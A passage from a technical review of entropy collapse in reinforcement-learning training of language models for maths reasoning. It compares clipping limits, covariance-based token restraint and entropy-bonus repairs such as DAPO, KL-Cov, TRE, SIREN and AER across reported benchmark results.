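
The last factor is slightly below 1 because GRPO measures the rewards against the group's own mean, not the policy's true success rate. With eight rollouts per problem, the formula gives:

| Success probability | Expected reward variance | Groups with both correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.219 | 99% |
| 80% or 20% | 0.140 | 83% |
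| 95% or 5% | 0.042 | 34% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.009 | 8% |

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates large even when only one rollout in a group has a different reward. If one of eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight rewards are equal, the group still contributes nothing.

The variance depends on the model's accuracy on each problem, not on its average accuracy. The two models in the pass@k example had the same average accuracy, but the one that solves every problem half the time has an expected variance of 0.219, while the one that always solves the same half of the problems has a variance of zero and learns nothing from these rewards. Entropy collapse pushes a policy towards the second case, since at zero entropy all rollouts for a problem are identical and so are either all correct or all wrong.

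GRPO stops learning from problems that the policy always solves. This may be harmless, since there are no errors left to correct and the correct solutions may still be varied. Problems that the policy always fails are more worrying, because GRPO can't improve on them until at least one rollout succeeds.

The run that Yu and colleagues excluded shows how hard it can be to recover. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Clip-Cov, dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH-500 within 400 steps. Its responses began running to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around that time, most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

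Lost entropy can also hinder learning on a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. In both orders, models first trained with GRPO did much worse on the second task than models first trained with DAPO, which had kept more entropy.

### Overconfidence

Entropy collapse also makes a model's probabilities less useful for judging whether an answer is right. Jin and colleagues computed the average log-probability per token for correct and wrong responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them, and it had the same effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

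Entropy terms of different strengths were added to the objective to test whether entropy was involved in the overconfidence. Penalising entropy made the overconfidence worse, while rewarding entropy reduced it. Because the experiment changed the entropy term deliberately, it is better evidence of a causal link between entropy and overconfidence than a correlation across unrelated models would be.

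However, part of the narrowing follows mathematically from low entropy. A policy's average token entropy is the average negative log-probability of the tokens it samples. At an entropy of 0.02 nats, the average log-probability is about −0.02, and since no log-probability can exceed zero, there is little room for a gap between correct and wrong responses. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the model ranks its answers less accurately, because tiny differences in probability could still put the correct ones first. To test this, researchers would need to compare how often a correct response has a higher probability than a wrong one before and after training.

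## Can limits on individual updates prevent entropy collapse?

Limits on individual updates often prevent entropy collapse. Changing one number in GRPO's clipping range can make entropy rise during training instead of falling towards zero, and several newer methods get a similar effect by limiting the updates from a small share of tokens. But the extra entropy improves pass@k more reliably than it improves accuracy, and limiting updates can't help a policy that has stopped earning any rewards.

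### Raising the ceiling for rare tokens

The usual clipping range lets the probability ratio move between 0.8 and 1.2 before the gradient stops. These limits are proportional, so a rare token can gain very little from one batch of rollouts. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling, because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. *DAPO* reports that in its early runs, the tokens that hit the ceiling had an average probability below 0.2.

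DAPO's "clip-higher" raises the ceiling to 1.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one batch. The ratio resets to 1 with each new batch, so a token that reaches the ceiling every time needs 13 batches to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 under the old limit and 10 under the new one. DAPO keeps the floor at 0.8 because a lower one would let training push unlikely tokens close to zero.

DAPO's developers added their changes to plain GRPO one after another and measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024:

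| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + ceiling of 1.28 | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42% |
| + discarding groups with equal rewards | 50% |

Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test, while discarding uninformative groups accounts for 8. The order of the additions may matter, because more varied rollouts produce more groups with both correct and wrong answers. Discarding uninformative groups was the last step, and it might have achieved less without clip-higher. Even so, the table gives little reason to credit DAPO's result mainly to clipping.

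### Why the two limits have opposite effects

The words "higher" and "lower" cause confusion in this literature, because increasing $\varepsilon$ for the lower bound lowers the floor on the ratio. Stating the bounds as ratios is clearer. The ceiling affects tokens with positive advantages, and the floor affects tokens with negative advantages.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues split the change in entropy into the effects of the rewards, the floor and the ceiling. Their argument depends on the fact that pretrained models give one token nearly all the probability at most positions. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Such a token can't become 20% more likely, and it rarely becomes 20% less likely within one batch,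 so the tokens that reach either limit are mostly rare ones. Compared with an unclipped update, the ceiling lowers entropy by stopping rare tokens from becoming more likely, and the floor raises it by stopping them from becoming rarer.

To isolate the effect of clipping, Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards, whose own effect on entropy averages out to zero. With the standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the upper limit's effect must outweigh the lower limit's. Some entropy collapse can therefore occur even when the model has nothing to learn. Entropy stayed roughly the same in a randomly initialized network, whose predictions were close to uniform.

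The proofs treat each token's logit as a separate parameter and assume simple gradient steps, and similar assumptions made the covariance rule unreliable for predicting single steps. Park and colleagues therefore checked the result with AdamW. They copied a Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimiser state after one update, then changed only the clipping for the next update. In that single update, the floor alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats and the ceiling alone lowered it by 0.0016 nats.

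With real rewards, entropy fell even without the ceiling, because training also suppresses wrong lines of reasoning. Removing the ceiling from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged (38.0% and 38.2%). The gain in pass@32 is about twice the standard deviation across the three runs. Removing the floor instead lowered both scores, but the drops could be due to chance.

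Jin and colleagues tested a wider set of limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy before training was 0.37 nats. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Floor | Ceiling | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
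| None | None | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Every change to a single limit moved entropy in the direction the theory predicts. Final entropy varied more than thirtyfold across settings, but accuracy varied by less than three percentage points, and no setting clearly beat the default. Removing both limits preserved much less entropy than raising the ceiling alone, probably because nothing then stopped training from suppressing rare tokens.

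*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also reports that a higher ceiling eased or even reversed the collapse, and that a lower floor made it worse. The best ceiling probably depends on the model. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that clip-higher helped already post-trained models explore, and that a small model's performance seemed to increase steadily with the ceiling.

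### How much can entropy change in one batch?

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's ratio stays within the clipping range, entropy at that position stays within a similar range:

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,H_{\text{old}} \;\le\; H_{\text{new}} \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}$$

To prove the lower bound, suppose every token keeps at least 80% of its old probability. The new distribution is then a mixture of 80% of the old distribution and 20% of some other one. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so the new entropy is at least 80% of the old. Swapping the old and new distributions in this argument gives the upper bound.

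Under DAPO's limits, one batch could therefore reduce entropy by at most 20% or raise it by at most 28%. Because losses compound, ten batches that each cut entropy by 20% would leave only 11% of the original, so even strict limits would slow a collapse without preventing it.

Clipping also doesn't strictly enforce the limits, because it only sets a sampled token's gradient to zero once its ratio has left the range. One large step can carry the ratio well past the limit, and clipping doesn't pull it back. Updates to other tokens keep changing the sampled token's probability through the softmax and the shared parameters. The theorem explains why a higher ceiling leaves more room for entropy to rise, but a real run can exceed the theorem's bounds.

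### Rounding can undo the asymmetry

Common training software converts a model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, before it computes the probability ratio. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the computed ratio slightly too high on average. In their measurements, tokens reached the clipping ceiling more often and the floor less often than with exact numbers. Rounding therefore has an effect like lowering both the ceiling and the floor, whereas DAPO raises the ceiling.

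The average bias is too small to explain much: less than 0.01% for a token with a probability near 1%, if the rounding errors are independent. The coarse spacing of the numbers probably matters more. Near that probability, neighbouring log-probabilities are 0.031 apart, so the computed ratio can be 1.169 or 1.206 but nothing in between. A nominal ceiling of 1.2 therefore takes effect, on average, at a true ratio of about 1.19. The nearest possible values to the floor of 0.8 are 0.804 and 0.779, so it takes effect at about 0.79. Both shifts are in the direction that Petrenko and colleagues measured.

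They fixed the problem by keeping the outputs in full precision, and also switched training to float16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits than bfloat16. With both changes, entropy rose rapidly instead of collapsing in a DAPO run with Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but it shows that some published cases of entropy collapse may come partly from number formats. Anyone who compares clipping methods needs to know which format each run used.

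The study's best AppWorld scores came from RLOO, which makes a single update per batch and doesn't rely on clipping. Qwen3-32B trained with RLOO in float16 solved 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Making only one update per batch slows training, because the system can't generate new rollouts while it trains on earlier ones.

### Adjusting the ceiling during training

A fixed ceiling of 1.28 can also raise entropy too far. In some of Petrenko and colleagues' DAPO runs, entropy increased out of control. Their remedy, ADAPO, keeps the floor at 0.8 and adjusts the ceiling after each iteration:

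- If entropy is below its level in the first iteration, ADAPO multiplies $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ by 1.05, up to a maximum of 0.32.
- If entropy is above that level, ADAPO multiplies $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.20.

From DAPO's setting of 0.28, the upper clipping limit can reach its maximum in three iterations or its minimum in seven. ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO. *BAPO* (2025) independently proposed adaptive clipping on the grounds that tokens beyond the limits no longer contribute to the change in entropy, so moving the limits changes which tokens contribute.

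However, adjusting the ceiling changes training only when ratios reach it. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *STARE* that ratios stay close to 1 when training uses fresh rollouts, so clip-higher has almost no effect.

### Restraining the tokens that lower entropy most

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that choose tokens by their contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage, since a positive covariance lowers entropy. Both methods first give every sampled token in the batch a score:

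$$c_i = \big(\log \pi(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(\hat{A}_i - \bar{A}\big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch, and the average of all the scores is the covariance itself.

**Clip-Cov** randomly picks a few tokens whose scores fall within a set range and drops their gradients. The number picked is a fixed share of all tokens in the batch, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes.

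**KL-Cov** ranks all tokens by score and, for those at the top, penalises divergence from the policy that sampled the rollouts. *Two is better than one* (2026) implements the penalty as the absolute value of the log-ratio, $|\log \rho_i|$. The penalty is zero before the first update on a batch, so it can only restrain later updates.

Researchers disagree about what share of tokens to penalise. *Two is better than one* applies KL-Cov to 2% of them, compared with 0.02% in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026). Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, penalise about 5% and choose them with a different score.

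The highest scores often belong to unlikely tokens in wrong responses rather than likely tokens in correct ones. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.4 and the average advantage is zero. No log-probability can exceed zero, so a token from a rollout with an advantage of +1.73 scores at most 0.4 × 1.73 = 0.69. A token with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −0.58 scores (−4.6 + 0.4) × (−0.58) = 2.4. If the minimum score for selection were 1, Clip-Cov could select only the second token, and it would work much like a tighter floor by protecting rare tokens from further suppression.

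### Do Clip-Cov and KL-Cov improve results?

Cui and colleagues published their comparison in *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the verl training library. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.2% | 38.6% | 21.8% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 18.1% | 38.8% | 35.6% | 47.2% |
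| Clip-Cov | 22.1% | 40.4% | 32.3% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 22.6% | 40.6% | 36.8% | 52.2% |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. KL-Cov also raised average accuracy by 2.0 percentage points in the 7B model and 6.4 in the 32B model. The ranking of the two new methods, KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, is less certain because the published averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores by up to 1.3 points, and the plain means put Clip-Cov ahead at 7B.

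Jin and colleagues tested the same methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, together with two simpler ones. The first drops the gradients of a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. The second, positive-advantage reweighting, multiplies the loss on all positive-advantage tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. In its entropy-guided version, the weight starts at 0, then rises by 0.05 at each step when entropy is above the target of 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 when entropy is below it. The models trained only on mathematics, so the last column shows the effect on a different skill, measured by accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

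| Method | Final entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Random clipping | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |

The accuracy gain that Cui and colleagues found mostly disappears here, but every method improves pass@64. Random clipping matches Clip-Cov's mathematics accuracy, which suggests that choosing tokens carefully contributes little to that score, although Clip-Cov keeps more entropy and has a higher pass@64.

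Code accuracy fell under every method that preserved entropy. Pass@64 on code stayed between 33.8% and 34.9%, so the models could still solve about as many coding problems in 64 attempts, but less consistently. This is worse for someone who will take only one answer. Two other versions of reweighting, which raise the weight on a fixed schedule, did no better, with mathematics accuracy of 44.9% and 45.1%.

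Neither study repeated its runs enough to settle the disagreement about accuracy. Cui and colleagues saw their largest gains with the 32B model, a size that Jin and colleagues didn't test, so the benefit may grow with scale.

### A run that Clip-Cov didn't save

In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six methods, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy with the 3-billion-parameter model, despite ending with some of the lowest entropy. But in the 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%.

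Clip-Cov couldn't help because it scores tokens using their advantages. Rewards barely differed, so most advantages were zero, and in most updates no token scored high enough to be selected. Clip-Cov could also only remove updates, while the policy needed new successful rollouts to learn from. This was a single run, so it doesn't show that Clip-Cov caused the failure.

Changing the clipping ceiling may not be enough for other tasks either. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes five attempts to train a small search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first attempt and grew out of control in the next two. In the fourth, clip-higher alone was not enough. In the fifth, with Clip-Cov, entropy still oscillated, but by smaller amounts over time.

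### Training only on uncertain tokens

Another approach leaves most tokens out of the update. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while the top 20% had more than 0.67. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since". The lowest-entropy tokens tended to complete words, code or formulas.

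Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO but used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +24% |

Training on the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse, which is good evidence that most of the useful learning signal comes from a minority of tokens. The evidence that higher entropy caused the improvement is weaker, because the responses also became much longer, and longer reasoning can raise accuracy on its own. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, but it scored so poorly with either method that Wang and colleagues consider that result less convincing.

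Concentrating updates on uncertain tokens doesn't always protect entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that these tokens undergo the largest changes in entropy, so giving them more weight speeds up a collapse once entropy has started to fall. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding. They used DAPO's higher ceiling in all their main runs, and training raised entropy most at the positions that were already uncertain. Extra weight on those positions seems to amplify whatever change in entropy is already under way.

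### Reweighting rare tokens

STARE, the 2026 method from Luo and colleagues, takes the direction of each update into account and works without outdated rollouts. It starts from a formula for how one sampled token changes the entropy at its position, when that token has probability $p$ and advantage $\hat{A}$:

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta} = -\hat{A}\,\Phi(p), \qquad \Phi(p) = p(\log p + H) - \sum_v \pi(v)^2\big(\log \pi(v) + H\big)$$

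Here $\eta$ is the step size. For the earlier policy, which chooses "so", "then" and "but" with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, $\Phi$ is 0.14, −0.33 and −0.32 respectively. Reinforcing one sample of "then" therefore raises entropy more than twice as much as reinforcing one sample of "so" lowers it. But "so" is sampled far more often, and if all three words receive the same advantage, the expected effects cancel exactly.

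Luo and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any distribution. Rewards still have a weak tendency to favour likely tokens, but a small extra weight on unlikely tokens can reverse it. Under their assumptions, the extra weight needed is inversely proportional to response length.

Among tokens with positive advantages, STARE multiplies the advantages of the least probable ones by a factor above 1. A second version also reduces the penalty on improbable tokens in wrong responses. Both versions change GRPO only while the batch's average entropy is below a chosen target.

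STARE has much the same purpose as a higher ceiling and a tighter floor, but it changes the size of an update directly, so it can act on the first update of a batch. Luo and colleagues report that 7B models trained for more than 5,000 steps with entropy inside the target band, and 14B and 32B models for more than 1,500. STARE's average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 4% to 8% above that of DAPO and other methods. However, the target applies to average token entropy, so a policy can meet it by varying its wording while using fewer strategies.

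## Why do plain entropy bonuses often fail, and what repairs them?

The most direct way to keep a policy's entropy high is to reward the policy for it. Researchers have used such entropy bonuses in games and robotics since the 1990s, often with good results. In language models, a small bonus tends to do almost nothing, while a slightly larger one can turn the output into gibberish. Most repairs either restrict the bonus to plausible tokens or adjust its strength during training. Several experiments suggest that adjusting the strength matters more than restricting the tokens.

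### The objective and its origin

An entropy bonus adds the token entropies of a response to its reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response, and the coefficient $\lambda$ is the reward given per unit of entropy. Researchers call this approach maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, traces it to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng. It later became a common part of PPO and of soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm in robotics. The bonus helps because a policy that settles too early on a mediocre action stops trying better ones.

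Language-model implementations usually average entropy over tokens rather than summing it. But GRPO averages the reward term over tokens too, so the balance between reward and bonus still depends on the sum. Suppose a policy could gain 0.1 nats of entropy at each of 3,000 tokens. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the added bonus would equal the reward for 0.3 correct answers at $\lambda = 0.001$ and 1.5 at $\lambda = 0.005$. At the higher setting, the policy would do better by giving up the correct answer to gain the entropy.

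### Too many tokens and too many steps

An Atari game offers about ten actions at each step, and a random one usually does little harm. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, very few of which make sense at any given point. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that on average fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million.

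An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability, whether or not the tokens that receive it make sense. A policy that divides its probability equally between two good continuations has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while one that spreads it evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 11.9. Even if a policy that is certain of its next token moves only 0.1% of the probability elsewhere, its entropy rises by 0.008 nats when that goes to one sensible alternative and by 0.020 nats when it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

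Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRE* that such leaks add up over a long response. If each step gives invalid tokens a total probability of $\varepsilon$, a response of $T$ tokens avoids them all with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, this probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and only 0.03% for 8,000.

This calculation assumes that every invalid token ruins the response, although a model can sometimes recover from one. Many samplers also filter out unlikely tokens at test time. Huang and colleagues tested their models with top-p sampling at 0.7, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach 70% probability, so a 0.1% leak could hardly have affected the test answers directly. The measured damage probably arose during training, when they sampled from the full vocabulary.

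Shen proves a bound on how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best possible reward. One term in the bound is

$$\lambda\big(T\log|V| - \log N^*\big)$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N^*$ the number of optimal responses. The term grows with vocabulary and length, and shrinks when more responses are optimal. With $\lambda = 0.001$, 1,000 tokens and one optimal response, it comes to 11.9. A policy can't lose more than 1 when the maximum reward is 1, so the bound identifies what makes the problem worse but not how bad it is. Shen also simulated a task with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

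### A narrow range of useful strengths

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two coefficients for the entropy bonus. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. The model's distribution over the first token became nearly uniform, and its answers to a competition problem were meaningless strings. At 0.001, entropy did not explode, but the bonus barely slowed its usual collapse. Any useful fixed coefficient for this model must therefore lie in a narrow range, if one exists.

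Huang and colleagues tested how the effect of an entropy bonus depends on response length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different token limits. On MATH, a set of competition problems, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped at a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried lowered accuracy at limits of 4,096 and above. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation with a given result, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, essentially to zero, at 512 tokens.

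These results support the leak explanation, but only the strong bonus did severe damage. With a bonus of 0.001, the same model scored 0.4 points lower on MATH and 0.9 lower on Countdown at the longest limits, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.1 and 0.2 points higher. Differences that small could be due to chance, since Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

The right strength for an entropy bonus also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on easy and hard mathematics problems. Moderately larger entropy coefficients raised accuracy on the hard problems and lowered it on the easy ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both while responses became much longer.

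### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

One repair is to compute the entropy bonus over only a set of likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The bonus then doesn't reward the policy for moving probability to tokens outside the set.

The number of tokens kept varies greatly. Shen's method, AEnt, drops the least likely 25% to 33% of the vocabulary. This leaves about 100,000 tokens, almost all of them still invalid, and lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. AEnt did improve on a plain bonus, but it is hard to credit the improvement to removing invalid tokens.

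Huang and colleagues' method, TRE, is much stricter. One version keeps only the two most likely tokens, and the other keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach 99%. The second version adapts to the context. If one token already has a probability of 0.99, the set contains only that token and the bonus is zero. The fixed pair can cause trouble there because it rewards the policy for giving probability to a second token even when only one is right. On Countdown, the average probability of the top token fell to about 0.67 midway through training with the fixed pair. With the 99% set, it fluctuated at first but soon settled at about 0.9.

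Widening the set from 99% to 99.9% lowered the small model's Countdown accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%, as the leak explanation predicts. However, TRE also multiplies its bonus by $\log|V|/\log k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens kept. This factor is 17 when two tokens are kept, so comparing TRE with the plain bonus at the same coefficient doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller set.

SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, computes entropy over only the likely tokens at each position and applies the bonus only where entropy is highest, often at words such as "then" that direct the argument. It penalises the squared difference between the entropy at those positions and its value at the start of training, instead of rewarding entropy without limit.

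Jiang and colleagues removed each part in turn and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% |
| All tokens in the vocabulary | 43.1% | 49.2% |
| All positions in the response | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| No entropy target | 30.6% | 44.3% |
| Entropy target only | 43.6% | 52.3% |

The target mattered most. Without it, entropy rose too far even with both restrictions in place and a coefficient of 0.0001, so limiting the bonus to plausible tokens evidently isn't enough to keep entropy under control.

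Hu and colleagues provide the cleanest test of the leak explanation. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in three ways and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, which was 57.9% with no bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the full vocabulary, and 58.1% with the same bonus over likely tokens only. Restricting the bonus to likely tokens removed the harm but gave almost no gain over using no bonus. The test has 30 problems, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each training setup only once.

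Their own method, Info-GRPO, tries to move variety from individual tokens to whole responses. Half of the 16 rollouts for each problem use the ordinary prompt. The other half use a prompt that also names a random seed, such as a number from 1 to 10. The method then adds

$$\lambda\big(\alpha H_{\text{plain}} - H_{\text{seeded}}\big)$$

to the objective, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The idea comes from mutual information, which is high when responses differ between seeds but are predictable once the seed is known. Setting $\alpha = 1$ comes closest to the exact definition, but it cut accuracy on AIME 2024 to 52.5%, while $\alpha = 0.5$ reached 62.1%.

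Info-GRPO lowered token entropy faster than plain GRPO did, even though the embeddings of its responses varied between seeds. This is a counterexample to the assumption that exploration requires high token entropy. The evidence that the seeds caused the higher accuracy is weaker. Adding seeds without the extra term lowered another model's average accuracy from 45.0% to 42.2%, and nobody has tested the full objective with one fixed seed. The gain might come partly from the term that makes seeded responses more certain.

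### Adjusting the strength during training

The other repair is to treat the coefficient like a thermostat. The bonus that Jin and colleagues applied only below a target entropy was a simple version. Zhang and colleagues' method, AER, sets the target $H^*$ to a fraction of the model's initial entropy, 40% in their main experiments, and updates the coefficient after each step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(H^* - H_t)\big)$$

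The sign function is +1 when the current entropy $H_t$ is below the target and −1 when it is above, so the coefficient rises or falls by a fixed amount $\eta$. Setting the target relative to the starting entropy is useful because initial entropy varies widely between models. AEnt uses a band instead of a single target and changes the coefficient in proportion to how far entropy is outside the band.

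AER also gives harder problems a larger bonus. It multiplies the coefficient by $\max(0, \rho - g)/\rho$, where $g$ is the share of rollouts in which the policy solves the problem. With $\rho = 0.2$, problems the policy never solves get the full bonus, those it solves 10% of the time get half, and those it solves at least 20% of the time get none. Average accuracy was highest, at 55.8%, with $\rho = 0$, where only problems with no correct rollouts get a bonus. GRPO's advantages are all zero on those problems, so the bonus doesn't compete with the reward.

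Zhang and colleagues compared the parts of AER using Qwen3-8B-Base. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 46.0% with GRPO and 48.8% with a tuned fixed coefficient. Adapting the coefficient to the target raised it to 53.5%, and adding the difficulty weights raised it to 55.4%.

Shen found a smaller benefit from an adaptive coefficient, which scored about the same as a constant one but prevented a late surge in entropy that filled responses with repetitive reasoning. The two results may differ because Shen's constant coefficient worked well until the middle of training, by which time the model had already learned most of what it would learn.

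### How large are the gains?

The table compares accuracy with no bonus, a fixed plain bonus and the repaired version. TRE's figures are for MATH alone, and the others are averages over several mathematics benchmarks. Skywork-OR1 is an earlier training method that also adapts its entropy coefficient.

| Repair | Model | No bonus | Plain bonus | Repaired | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
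| AEnt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% | None tested |
| AEnt | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% | None tested |
| SIREN | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% | 44.5% (KL-Cov) |
| TRE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 73.8% (KL-Cov) |
| Info-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0% | Not tested | 49.1% | 48.0% (Skywork-OR1) |
| AER | Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% | 55.0% (Clip-Cov) |

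Every repair beat plain training, but the margins over the best alternative are mostly two points or less, and none of the reported results show how much scores vary across repeated training runs. AEnt has the weakest comparison, because Shen tested it only against GRPO and a fixed bonus, then reported the checkpoint with the highest average test score. SIREN's plain-bonus baseline used the coefficient of 0.001 that had barely affected entropy, so a better-tuned bonus might have closed some of the gap. SIREN's largest gains, in majority voting on AIME 2024 and 2025, were two problems on each test.

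*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partly independent check by running AER as a baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. AER averaged 32.4% and GRPO 30.3%, a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 9.4 in AER's original study. The method *PAEC* proposes gives more weight to positions where the top two tokens are close in probability, and adds a penalty if entropy there falls below a floor. It averaged 32.7%, almost the same as AER, but did better with majority voting (41.6% against 38.7%). These results come from one small model and are weak evidence that choosing where to regularize entropy adds much to choosing the right strength.

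### REPO: an entropy bonus inside the advantage

Petrenko and colleagues apply the bonus by changing the advantage. Their method, Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO), replaces the advantage $A$ of each sampled token $a$ with

$$A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta L, \qquad L = \log\pi(a \mid s) + H(s)$$

As before, $L$ is the token's log-probability minus the average, so it is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.7 for "so", 0.2 for "then" and 0.1 for "but", $L$ is 0.45, −0.81 and −1.50 respectively. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of +1 becomes 0.96 for "so", 1.08 for "then" and 1.15 for "but".

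This is an entropy bonus in another form. Differentiating the entropy gives

$$\nabla H(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[L\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

and the policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the same factor, $\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)$. Subtracting $\beta L$ from the advantage therefore adds $\beta\nabla H$ to the expected gradient, exactly as a bonus with coefficient $\beta$ would.

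This form of REPO uses less memory than a direct entropy bonus. The direct bonus needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which comes to 1.2 billion numbers for one response of 8,000 tokens, or about 5 gigabytes in single precision. REPO needs only the log-probability of each sampled token, which training computes anyway. But its expected gradient is the same as the direct bonus's, so it still rewards moving probability to nonsense tokens.

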